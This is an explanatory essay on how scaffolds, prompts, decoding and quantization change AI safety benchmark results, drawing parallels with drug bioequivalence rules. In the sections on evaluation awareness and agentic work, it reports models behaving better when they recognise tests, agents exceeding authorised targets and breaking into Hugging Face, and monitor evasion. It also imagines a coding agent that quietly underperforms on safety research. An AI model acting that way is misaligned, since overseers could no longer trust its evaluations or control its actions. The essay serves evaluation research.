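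Gringras offers a partial explanation. Some of the sub-questions that models wrote for their workers repeated the user's politics, values or stated opinions. Opus 4.6 repeated these details for about half the questions, and it resisted the user's view in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 repeated them for about a quarter. Perhaps a model that splits a task more thoroughly also passes on more of the user details that invite flattery. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways.

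Averages can also hide losses within a single benchmark. Map-reduce raised the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score mainly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, which a developer worried about misuse would count as a loss.

Changing the configuration affected some models' scores much more than others'. Within a benchmark, the gap between a model's best and worst configuration averaged 27.7 points for DeepSeek and 6.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. A safety result for Gemini 3 Pro would therefore probably carry over to a new scaffold more often than one for DeepSeek. But evaluators could only find this out by testing both models in several scaffolds, and a new version of either might behave differently.

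### Answer format and the single safety score

Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised measured safety by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. It also changed which model was least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 led in open-ended form, with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

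These differences reflect changes in both the question format and the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and another language model graded the open-ended ones. Lenient grading could have produced some of the gain. It seems unlikely that the grading was lenient on every benchmark, because the open-ended format lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2 points. But each benchmark had its own grading instructions, so grading may have been lenient on some of them.

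Scoring rules also affected other results. Many evaluators detect refusals by searching for typical phrases. Under scaffolding, one of Gringras's secondary measures of DeepSeek's caution fell by 14.2 points when scored this way, but rose by 3.6 when scored by a language model. Phrase searches would have created, reversed or overstated four of five such secondary findings.

Gringras's figures changed between versions. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's post about an earlier version, reported a 16.2-point effect of format on BBQ, with scores of 83.0% for multiple-choice and 99.2% for open-ended questions. In the October revision, the multiple-choice score is 94.3% and the open-ended score is unchanged. The post also gave Gemini a sycophancy score, which the revision drops because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered those 2,000 requests instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Even a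 careful evaluator can publish a result for the wrong model if the service sends requests to a different one.

The revision also estimates how much of the variation in answers each factor accounts for. The choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The last figure may seem to show that scaffolds hardly matter, but with answers that are either safe or unsafe, such shares are small even for large effects. The overall rate of safe answers was about 73.7%, so the variance of a single answer is

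0.737 × 0.263 ≈ 0.194.

The four configurations scored 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The variance of these rates is about 0.0009, which is 0.4% of the total variance and close to the published share. A scaffold that adds one unsafe answer for every 14 questions therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Differences between models account for only 1.5%, although when asked directly, Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% and Llama 4 scored 67.0%.

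A developer might still hope to average everything into one safety score. Gringras tested this idea with a reliability coefficient,

*G* = *V*₁ / (*V*₁ + *V*₂),

where *V*₁ is the variance of lasting differences between models and *V*₂ is the variance that comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. If *G* is near 1, a different set of tests would rank the models in much the same way. The estimate is 0.251. With *V*₁ at about 0.0007, lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, against 4.5 points for differences that depend on the choice of tests. The 95% interval for *G* runs from 0.000 to 0.879, however, because only five models had complete data. Gringras concludes that developers should not base release decisions on such an average. The data are too few to show that the average is worthless.

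Gringras states most of the study's other limits. The scaffolds were plausible defaults without web search or document retrieval, and the benchmarks did not cover deception, sabotage or dangerous capabilities. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, and Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus 4.6 from the results shrinks the loss from map-reduce to 5.6 points.

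### Which of two models is safer?

A buyer who only wants the safer of two models might not care if test settings change the scores, as long as the ranking stays the same. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested whether rankings hold, using three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) and five benchmarks of bias, toxicity, truthfulness and refusal. The study varied the prompt template, the decoding settings, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. A program scored the answers either by reading the text the model wrote or by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers. These choices gave 48 valid configurations on four of the benchmarks and 12 on the fifth.

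For two models A and B, let *N*₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, *N*₋ the number in which B does, and *N* the total including ties. Li and colleagues define the reversal rate

*r* = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / *N*.

They prove that *r* is zero exactly when no two configurations in the grid give opposite winners, because the smaller win count is zero only if one of the models never wins. The rate can't exceed one half. A rate of zero still allows ties, and it covers only configurations in the grid.

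The four simplest configurations on TruthfulQA, all at temperature 0 and without worked examples, illustrate the measure.

| Prompt | Scoring | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | Written text | Yi, Mistral, Qwen |
| The question, then "Answer:" | Probabilities | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| An introduction, the question and a list of options | Written text | Qwen, Yi, Mistral |
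| An introduction, the question and a list of options | Probabilities | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

Mistral beats Qwen in three configurations and loses in the fourth, so *r* is 1/4. The two configurations that use written text differ only in the prompt, and changing it reverses the order. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were selected, because the rankings held in three different samples of about 236 questions, except for one tie between Qwen and Yi.

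In the full grid, each benchmark had at least one pair of models whose order could reverse. The pair that reversed most often on TruthfulQA did so in 23 of 48 configurations, and the pair that reversed most often on XSTest did so in 14 of 48. On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any of the six possible rankings by choosing the configuration. Reporting the settings wouldn't prevent this, because someone who wanted a particular model to win could pick a suitable configuration and describe it honestly.

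Evaluators don't pick configurations at random from this grid, so the reversal rate is not the probability that a published ranking is wrong. Some reversals also come from comparing two different measurements. When Li and colleagues kept only the results scored by probabilities, all 12 configurations on TruthfulQA gave the same ranking. An agreed scoring method would have prevented the reversals on that benchmark, but some remained on the other four.

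Evaluators can also get different scores when their nominal settings are the same. Li and colleagues ran Qwen on TruthfulQA through three widely used evaluation packages under these conditions, and it scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. The packages differed in which pieces of text they compared probabilities for. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran one mathematics test on the same model with the same style of prompt in 2024 and got different results, which they traced to differences in how they had read the answers and limited the tokens.

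### Asking the same question again

Safety results vary somewhat with decoding settings even when an evaluator holds everything else constant. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that initialize random sampling). Another language model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received answers in more than one category.

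That range overstates how unstable the models were, because it counts a change from a refusal to a hedged partial answer the same as a change to full compliance. Many of the least stable prompts asked for song lyrics or passages from books, where the right answer is debatable. At temperature 0, where all five seeds should give the same text, 9.5% of prompts still produced different decisions, possibly because of rounding on the chips. At temperature 1, the share was 19.6%. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, so less consistent refusals did not mean more harmful answers overall.

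Results on individual prompts matter more to an attacker, who can resend the same prompt. In 20 attempts, one request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. At that rate, three attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one full answer. A developer who tested this prompt only once could have recorded a refusal.

A single answer matched the most common result of the 20 runs 92.4% of the time, compared with 95.0% for three answers and 97.8% for ten. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt. Three may be enough to estimate an average refusal rate, but they are too few to find prompts that succeed once in twenty attempts. Larsen did not test larger models, whose answers may vary less.

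### Behaviour in longer work

Benchmarks of short questions don't measure how a model behaves when it works alone for hours. Some earlier studies that Gringras reviews come closer to measuring this. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training based on human feedback did not prevent misaligned behaviour when a model went from chatting to working as an agent. Yin and colleagues tested embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, on 750 tasks and found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

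A scaffold can also make agents safer. Rosser and Foerster searched automatically for safer multi-agent scaffolds and improved safety by 79.4%. By comparison, ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds had tiny average effects in Gringras's experiment, perhaps because the questions were short and nobody had optimised the scaffolds.

The stated purpose of a task could also matter, but a list of settings wouldn't normally include it because it is part of the user's request. Suppose Heron Code, the invented coding agent, quietly did worse work whenever users described a project as safety research. It could then produce good work on only one of two projects, even with the same weights, tools, budget and system prompt. When reporting a safety result for such a model, evaluators would need to describe the test tasks as well as the configuration.

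A product's instructions could also improve behaviour. Suppose Heron Code's system prompt told it to report every obstacle, such as a missing file. A customer who built a different agent on the same model, without that instruction, might see more obstacles go unreported. A test that included the instruction would describe Heron Code but would be a worse guide for that customer than a test without it.

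Having several agents work together also changes the scaffold. If Heron Code divided its projects among five copies of itself, each copy might leave a problem for another to handle, and nobody would check the whole project, so its developer could not rely on tests of one copy.

Gringras's multi-agent scaffold could not have revealed such a problem, because in it one copy of a model only reviewed another copy's answer to a short question. Both arrangements are called "multi-agent", but a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

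### When a model recognises a test

The set-up of an alignment test may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Evaluators can't let a model harm real people, so they invent companies, files and opportunities to misbehave. A model may suspect a test if it notices that the company has no history or that the chance to misbehave is oddly convenient. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use. The score may also understate this, because a model that takes the scenario for a game may do things it would not do to a real company.

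The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the test cases, misbehaves at rate *r*₁ in those and at rate *r*₀ in the rest. The evaluator then measures

*m* = *a* · *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *r*₀.

Suppose Heron Code misbehaves in 0.5% of cases it recognises as tests and in 5% of others. If it recognises 60% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 2.3%. If a new version recognises 90% and is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate falls to 0.95%. The new version looks more than twice as safe, but customers whose work never resembles a test would still see misbehaviour 5% of the time.

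This possibility complicates the results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the AI publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so the true rate of awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this awareness undermined its own tests.

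The drop from 48% to zero may still be a real improvement. It could come from better training, from the model recognizing the test, or from both, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. An evaluator could compare realistic and artificial versions of the same scenario, or check whether the model misbehaves more when it doesn't mention being tested. The second method becomes less reliable as models write down less of their reasoning.

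Test instructions can matter just as much. According to OpenAI, models of the Astra class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, but this finding comes largely from tests in which the models were told to do so. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also reports that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across its alignment evaluations. These findings are compatible because the first is about what a model can do when instructed and the second is about what it tends to do. A model card that reported only one finding, without the test instructions, would mislead readers about the other.

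Evaluation awareness is a reason to test models in the configuration that customers use, including its system prompt and tools, because a stripped-down set-up probably looks more like a test. It is also a reason to doubt that an exact list of settings can guarantee the same behaviour. Heron Code could run with identical settings in a test and in a customer's office, and still behave differently because of signs that its work has consequences.

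### Changes that made little difference

Many changes, however, had small effects. Besides map-reduce, Gringras tried a scaffold that gave the whole question to each of three workers and then combined their answers. In multiple choice, this scaffold and direct questioning both produced 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100. In open-ended form, the scaffold produced 837 and direct questioning produced 843. Quadrupling the number of calls barely changed the totals when every worker could read the whole question.

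Numerical precision also mattered little in most cases. Li and colleagues compared their models at 4 and 16 bits per weight in 54 matched cases and found a median change of 1.7 points. The ranking of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. They also reran the simplest configurations with larger models from two of the families. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst configuration fell from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. If that pattern extended to the largest models, some of the instability in these studies would be limited to small models. On TruthfulQA, however, the gap grew in both families, reaching 63.1 points for the larger Qwen.

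Most of the harmless changes left the model's input intact and added no instruction about what to look for. The harmful ones tended to remove part of the question, add pressure to find faults, or alter how a program read the answer. This pattern makes it reasonable to expect a safety result to hold under some changes, and it is a reason not to treat every new setting as a new product. But there were exceptions. ReAct kept the question intact and still lost 5.2 points on XSTest and OR-Bench, and in one case changing the precision alone moved Yi's XSTest score by 20.7 points.

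A small change in the average score can also hide many changes in individual answers. On a set of factual questions about AI that Gringras used as a control, map-reduce lowered the average score by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, a share called churn. High churn may be acceptable if all the questions are equally important, but it is more worrying in a test of harmful requests, because starting to help with a weapon isn't offset by starting to refuse a request for song lyrics.

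The evidence for testing each configuration is therefore strongest where a scaffold rewrites or divides the input, or where a developer adds instructions about safety. It is weaker for routine changes to serving software or the number of calls. But nearly all the reassuring results come from short questions with known answers. Neither Gringras nor Li and colleagues tested agents on long tasks, where a scaffold has many more chances to change what a model does.

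## What do drug regulators require when a formulation changes?

A drug regulator approves a finished product made with a specified recipe and process. The active molecule may be only a small part of that product. The rest is excipients, such as fillers, binders, lubricants and coatings. Excipients can determine how much of the drug reaches the blood and how fast, even though they don't treat the disease.

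A new formulation of an approved drug needs new evidence, but usually far less than a new drug does. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately approved three formulations of the antidepressant bupropion under the brand name Wellbutrin. It approved a tablet taken three times a day in 1985, a slower one taken twice a day in 1996, and one taken once a day in 2003. The manufacturer did not have to prove again that bupropion relieves depression. According to the FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence*, from April 2008, the agency relied on evidence that the slower tablets produced similar blood levels.

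### Phenytoin and digoxin

BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* describes an earlier period when regulators required only that a tablet contain the right amount of drug, and nobody compared a new formulation with the old one in people.

Phenytoin prevents epileptic seizures but becomes toxic at blood levels not far above effective levels. In 1968 and 1969, patients in Australia developed signs of phenytoin poisoning. Tyrer, Eadie and colleagues (1970) found in *Outbreak of anticonvulsant intoxication in an Australian city* that all the affected patients they studied in Brisbane took the same brand. Blood levels were above the therapeutic range in 87% of them, and a lower dose relieved the poisoning in every case. The manufacturer had changed an excipient in the capsules several months before the outbreak.

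Silva, Davies and Löbenberg (2018) recount in *Are Excipients Inert?* that the manufacturer had replaced calcium sulphate with lactose. Calcium sulphate had kept the body from absorbing some of the phenytoin, and lactose did not. The new capsule was arguably better, since less of the drug went to waste, but it was dangerous because doctors had adjusted their patients' doses to the old one. Researchers proposed in 1972 that the drug and calcium sulphate reacted inside the dry capsule. Silva and colleagues could not fully confirm this, because in their experiments the two reacted only when water was present. But nobody needed to know the mechanism to prevent the poisonings, because comparing the blood levels that the two capsules produced would probably have revealed the problem before the new one went on sale.

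Tablets of the heart drug digoxin differed even more, despite having the same label. In 1971 Lindenbaum and colleagues measured blood levels after people took tablets from four manufacturing lots. *Appraisal of digoxin bioavailability and pharmacokinetics in relation to cardiac therapy* (Wagner, 1974) used their data to calculate how much digoxin each lot had delivered over five hours. The other three lots delivered 71%, 28% and 14% as much as the leading brand, Lanoxin. The lots at 71% and 14% came from the same company.

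Only the weakest lot failed the official test of how much the drug content varied from tablet to tablet, so the lot at 28% passed. Even in the weakest lot, the main problem was that the digoxin stayed inside the tablet's particles. Its tablets released 1.2% of their digoxin when Wagner's group stirred them in water for two hours.

A change in the manufacturing process can have a similar effect. In May 1972 the maker of Lanoxin changed its process in the United Kingdom, and patients then absorbed about twice as much digoxin from each tablet. *An outbreak of digoxin intoxication* (1977) reports poisonings after another manufacturer made an unannounced change.

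According to BEBAC, FDA officials at first attributed such differences to uneven drug content. The Office of Technology Assessment (1974), which advised the US Congress, set up a panel on the question in April 1974 and reported that July. The FDA issued bioequivalence rules in 1977.

### The bioequivalence trial

Two formulations are bioequivalent if they deliver similar amounts of the drug to the body at a similar rate. The FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995) outlines the usual trial. Researchers randomly assign half the volunteers to take the new formulation first and half to take the old one first. The volunteers fast for at least ten hours, swallow a single dose with 240 millilitres of water, and give blood samples until most of the drug has left the body. After a gap, each volunteer takes the other formulation. This crossover design compares each person's results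 on the two formulations, so differences in how much people absorb don't distort the comparison.

Each volunteer's blood samples give a curve of drug concentration over time for each formulation. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and the highest point (Cmax) is the peak concentration. Cmax also reflects how fast the drug enters the blood, since a tablet that releases its drug slowly produces a lower peak.

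For each measure, statisticians estimate the ratio of the new formulation to the old. They work with logarithms because differences between formulations tend to be proportional. A tablet that delivers 10% less lowers a high blood level by more units than a low one, but by the same amount on a log scale. The trial succeeds if the 90% confidence intervals for the AUC and Cmax ratios both lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical on the log scale, at ±0.223, because if the new tablet delivers 80% as much as the old one, the old one delivers 125% as much as the new.

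Suppose 24 volunteers complete a trial, and the same person's exposure typically varies by 20% from one dose to the next. If *R* is the estimated ratio, the interval on the log scale is

ln *R* ± *t* · *s* · √(2/*n*),

where *n* is the number of volunteers, *s* is the within-person standard deviation of the logarithms (0.198 for a variation of 20%), and *t* is 1.717 for a trial of this size. The part after the ± sign comes to 0.098. An estimated ratio of 0.95 has a logarithm of −0.051, so the interval runs from −0.149 to 0.047, or from 86% to 105%, and the formulation passes. At a ratio of 0.88 the interval runs from 79.8% to 97.1%, and the formulation fails.

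To pass a trial of this size, the estimated ratio has to be between about 88% and 113%, a narrower range than the 80% limit suggests. More volunteers would narrow the interval. With 26, the ratio of 0.88 would just pass, because the lower end of the interval would be 80.1%.

### Why finding no difference isn't enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two formulations are the same and measures the evidence against it. A non-significant result can mean that the formulations are alike or that the trial was too small to detect a difference. Suppose a company tests only six volunteers, with the same 20% variation, and estimates a ratio of 80%. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 63% to 102%, so the new tablet might deliver over a third less of the drug. If regulators accepted a non-significant difference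 as proof that the formulations were equivalent, companies would have a reason to run small, careless trials.

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) starts from the opposite assumption, that the formulations differ too much, and the company has to provide evidence against this in both directions. One test tries to rule out a true ratio of 0.80 or less, and the other a true ratio of 1.25 or more. With *SE* for the standard error, *s* · √(2/*n*), the test statistics are

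*t*₁ = (ln *R* − ln 0.80) / *SE* and *t*₂ = (ln 1.25 − ln *R*) / *SE*.

In the trial with 24 volunteers, *SE* is 0.057, and both statistics have to exceed 1.717. If the measured ratio is 0.95, they are about 3.0 and 4.8. If it is 0.88, the first is only 1.67, so the trial has not ruled out a ratio of 0.80. Each test has a 5% error rate, so a formulation whose true ratio is at or beyond a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. A formulation passes both tests exactly when its 90% interval is inside the limits, because the interval leaves 5% on each side.

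A formulation can pass even when the trial detects a real difference. In one trial of generic bupropion taken with food, the AUC was 108% of the brand's, with a confidence interval from 101.4% to 115.4%. The interval excludes 100%, so an ordinary test would have found a significant difference, but the whole interval is well within the limits. An equivalence trial shows only that a difference is smaller than some margin. Regulators have to set that margin before the trial, based on a medical judgement about how much difference patients can tolerate.

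Two generics can also each be equivalent to the brand without being equivalent to each other. If one delivers 90% as much as the brand and another delivers 112%, the second delivers 24% more than the first. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* compared three generics of each of 14 drugs with one another. In the unadjusted analysis, only one of the 42 comparisons failed on AUC and one on Cmax, so the problem seems to be rare for ordinary drugs.

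### Drugs with a narrow safe range

A difference of 20% may be too much for a drug whose effective dose is close to a harmful one. The FDA's 1995 list of such drugs includes phenytoin, lithium and the blood thinner warfarin. European regulators narrow the limits for such drugs to about 90% to 111%. The FDA sets tighter limits the less the original drug's blood levels vary between doses in the same person.

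Under the narrower European limits, the ratio of 0.95 in the worked example, with its interval from 86% to 105%, would fail. With only 24 volunteers and 20% variation, the new formulation's estimated exposure would have to be within 1% of the old formulation's to pass. A company would therefore need to recruit more volunteers or give each volunteer each formulation more than once.

A formulation that meets regulators' requirements is still equivalent only on average. Appleton, Eadie and colleagues compared three brands of phenytoin in a crossover study (*Blood Phenytoin Concentrations Produced by Ingestion of Three Different Phenytoin Preparations*) and found them equivalent in general, but not for every patient.

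Doctors have reason to keep checking patients after a successful trial of a new formulation. In 2018 Pfizer made minor changes to the excipients in its phenytoin capsules. The new capsules were bioequivalent to the old ones, but the company still recommended measuring patients' blood levels seven to ten days after the switch. Thousands of patients in New Zealand took the capsules, and the country's monitoring centre received three reports of seizures in people who had been free of them for long periods (Medsafe, *Phenytoin (Dilantin) capsules formulation change*, 2019). All three had low phenytoin levels. Without a comparison group, three reports can't prove that the new capsules caused the seizures, but the low levels make it plausible.

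### Laboratory tests instead of human trials

Human trials are slow and expose healthy people to drugs they don't need, so regulators waive them when a laboratory test predicts absorption well enough. The usual substitute is a dissolution test, in which a machine stirs tablets in liquid and technicians measure how much of the drug has dissolved at set times. Under the FDA's 1995 guidance, a moderate change to the formulation of a highly soluble, easily absorbed drug needs no human trial if 85% of the drug dissolves in acid within 15 minutes.

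For drugs that dissolve or pass through the gut wall less easily, the manufacturer compares the dissolution curves of the old and new tablets. One measure is the similarity factor,

*f*₂ = 50 · log₁₀(100 / √(1 + *D*)),

where *D* is the average squared difference between the percentages dissolved at each time. Identical curves score 100, and curves that are 10 points apart throughout score just under 50. The FDA treats a score between 50 and 100 as a sign that the curves are similar.

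The phenytoin case illustrates the risk of such substitutes. Silva and colleagues made capsules with calcium sulphate and with lactose, the two fillers from the Australian outbreak, and compared how they dissolved in water. The *f*₂ score was 52, which counts as similar by this standard. These were not the original capsules, and 900 millilitres of water may have kept the phenytoin and calcium too dilute to react much. But a manufacturer that relied on this test alone could have repeated the Australian mistake.

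### Graded rules for changes after approval

Under the FDA's 1995 guidance, a manufacturer could not have relied on that test alone. The guidance is part of the SUPAC (Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes) series, which sorts changes into levels by how likely they are to affect the product. The levels for changes to the ingredients of ordinary, fast-releasing tablets and capsules are as follows.

| Level | Expected effect on the product | Example | Main evidence | Permission |
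|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to be detectable | Changing the amount of filler by up to 5% of the tablet's weight | Routine quality tests and stability data | None in advance; the company tells the FDA in its annual report |
| 2 | Could be significant | Changing the filler by more than 5% and up to 10% | Dissolution tests and stability data | The FDA has to approve the change first |
| 3 | Likely to be significant | Replacing the filler with a different substance | A human bioequivalence trial, unless a verified laboratory method predicts absorption | The FDA has to approve the change first |

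The Australian change would be Level 3 because the manufacturer replaced one excipient with another. For a drug with a narrow safe range, even a change in the amount of filler counts as Level 3 as soon as it exceeds the Level 1 limit.

The limits also depend on the ingredient. In a 200-milligram tablet, a Level 1 change could add 10 milligrams of filler but only half a milligram of magnesium stearate, a lubricant. Companies have to measure every change from the approved recipe, not from the last permitted change. Otherwise a company could add 10 milligrams of filler every year and end up with a very different tablet through Level 1 changes alone.

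SUPAC has separate levels for changes in the factory, batch size, equipment and process. Mixing the powder for longer is a Level 1 change if the new time is within the range the company has already validated, and a Level 2 change if it is outside. Switching from wet granulation, in which the manufacturer dampens the powder to form granules, to pressing dry powder directly is a Level 3 change and normally requires a human trial. Moving production to a different campus is also a Level 3 change, but the FDA asks only for laboratory data if the equipment and procedures stay the same. The guidance does not set levels for several changes made together or in quick succession, and the FDA tells companies to consult it about them.

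These levels were meant partly to reduce paperwork. Before them, companies needed the FDA's approval for more changes that were unlikely to matter. Congress wrote the graded approach into law in 1997, and a 2004 rule requires companies to assess the effect of every manufacturing change and file it as major, moderate or minor. In March 2026 the FDA asked for comments on whether to update the SUPAC guidances, most of which date from the 1990s. In its Federal Register notice, *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances* (2026), the agency said the basic approach remained relevant but later guidances might conflict with parts of it.

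### Generic bupropion

The system's best-known failure came from a waiver. In December 2006 the FDA approved Budeprion XL 300 mg, which Impax made and Teva sold as a generic version of the once-a-day Wellbutrin tablet. The companies had tested only the 150 mg tablet in people, and the FDA waived testing of the 300 mg tablet because it assumed the stronger one would behave the same way. Bupropion, the active ingredient, can cause seizures at high doses, so the agency's practice was to avoid giving the larger dose to healthy volunteers.

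The 150 mg tablet passed, but only narrowly on peak concentration. When volunteers took it without food, its peak concentration was 89% of the brand's, with an interval from 80.3% to 98.2%. It reached its peak after two to three hours, compared with five to six for the brand, but the rules set no limit on timing.

In the first half of 2007, the FDA received 85 reports of problems from people who had switched from the brand to the 300 mg generic. In 78 of them, the drug had become less effective against depression, and more than half of the patients who switched back reported improvement. The FDA defended the generic in a 2008 review. Depression returns in about 5% to 8% of patients in the first month of continued treatment, even when the drug works. If 10,000 people switched in a month, 500 to 800 would get worse even if the two products were identical.

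This arithmetic showed that the reports did not prove a difference, but it was not evidence of equivalence, because a weaker tablet would also have led to such reports. In *FDA's investigation of generic antidepressant called inadequate*, critics from ConsumerLab.com and The People's Pharmacy pointed out that the FDA's review had data only for the 150 mg tablet, while the complaints were about the 300 mg tablet.

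The FDA asked Impax and Teva to test the 300 mg tablet, including in patients who had reported problems. The companies abandoned the study in late 2011 because they could not recruit enough of these patients. In 2010, the FDA had already decided to sponsor its own trial, which gave the 300 mg tablets to 24 healthy volunteers. The FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) reports that the generic did not release bupropion at the same rate or to the same extent as the brand. This result was available in August 2012.

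The FDA asked Impax to withdraw the 300 mg tablet in September 2012, nearly six years after approval. The FDA's *Impax Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release Tablets* (2013) formally ended the approval the following March. Psychiatric News' *FDA Revokes Approval of 300 mg Generic* (2012) quotes the agency admitting that a "less-cautious approach" to studying the tablet could have produced the data earlier. The decision did not affect the 150 mg version, whose approval was based on a trial of that tablet.

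The FDA had approved four other 300 mg generics by the same extrapolation, and it now asked their makers for direct trials. Three products passed, but Watson's failed and the company agreed to withdraw it. The extrapolation had been right for three products and wrong for two, and nobody could have known which without testing them. The FDA changed its recommendations for bupropion trials. Some companies test every strength anyway. *Bioequivalence of Sandoz methylphenidate osmotic-controlled release tablet with Concerta®* (Schapperer, Daumann and colleagues, 2015) reports separate trials of the 18, 36 and 54 mg tablets of a generic drug for attention deficit disorder, plus one in which volunteers took the largest dose with food.

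An approved product can also lose its rating because the standard becomes stricter. Pink Sheet's trade press page *Watson's Bupropion XL Undone By Outlier Patient, Bankrupt CRO* (2013) also summarizes a later case involving tacrolimus, a drug with a narrow safe range. After the FDA tightened its testing recommendations, studies found that one company's generic might produce higher blood concentrations than the brand, and the agency downgraded the generic's rating. Five other generics showed no problems.

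The comparison with drugs would support similar rules for AI models only if someone showed that a short test can predict a model's safety in a new configuration as reliably as blood levels predict a drug's effects.

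## How could two configurations be shown to be equally safe?

Drug regulators compare blood levels because a short trial can measure them, whereas a drug's benefits may take months to appear. AI evaluators can often measure the behaviour itself by running the same test items under two configurations and counting how often the results differ. Most published work of this kind is about quantization, since companies often announce that a compressed model performs as well as the original. The same statistical methods apply to a new system prompt, scaffold or filter, and to an outsider's check of a model that another company serves.

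### A paired test

Before running any tests, the developer chooses an outcome to measure, such as whether the model gives a harmful answer, and sets a margin, the largest increase in harmful answers it would accept. The developer then tests both configurations on the same items, because different sets could vary in difficulty.

Suppose Heron Chat, the invented chatbot from earlier sections, gets a new system prompt. Its developer sends 5,000 harmful requests to the old version and the new one.

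| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 4,905 | 45 |
| Old version answers | 40 | 10 |

The old version answers 50 requests and the new one answers 55, so the net change is 5 requests, or 0.1 percentage points. Churn, the share of requests with a different outcome, is 85 out of 5,000, or 1.7%. If *n* is the number of items, the standard error of the net change is about

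√(churn / *n*),

which is 0.18 points here. The 90% confidence interval therefore runs from −0.2 to +0.4 points. With a margin of half a point, the new version passes, because the whole interval lies below the margin. With only 1,000 requests and the same percentages, the interval would reach +0.8 points, and the developer could not claim that the new prompt was as safe as the old one.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) applied this method to three small chat models, with a margin of 5 points in either direction. In one experiment, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits changed the outcome for 18.5% of the requests, but equally often in each direction. The interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points, which is within the margin, so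 the two versions counted as equivalent. Qwen2.5-3B failed the same test. It got worse on 68 requests and better on 33, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%.

Those figures come from a language model that graded the replies. Kaya also labelled a sample by hand, and on these labels Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose by 19.4 points instead of 6.2. Much of the disagreement was about replies that reached the 128-token limit just as the model began to help. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the grader often did not. For Llama-3.2-3B, the hand labels gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7 points, too wide to show equivalence. In Larsen's study, the share of harmful prompts that got inconsistent answers from one model also depended on the grader, at 32% with one and 27.3% with another. A developer that fixes its margin in advance but chooses the grader afterwards can still pick the result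 it prefers.

### One side or two

A drug formulation must deliver neither too much nor too little of the drug, since too much can be as dangerous as too little. A safety comparison usually needs only an upper limit on harmful answers, because a new version of Heron Chat that gave fewer of them would be acceptable. The developer only has to rule out that the new version is worse by the margin or more, which statisticians call a test of non-inferiority. If Δ is the true increase in harmful answers and *m* is the margin, the developer starts by assuming that Δ ≥ *m* and looks for evidence that Δ < *m*.

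Whether a higher score is worse depends on the claim. To keep a finding that Heron cannot break into a company network, the developer has to show that the new configuration is no more successful at intrusion than the old one. For a refusal test, it has to show that the new configuration refuses at least as many harmful requests.

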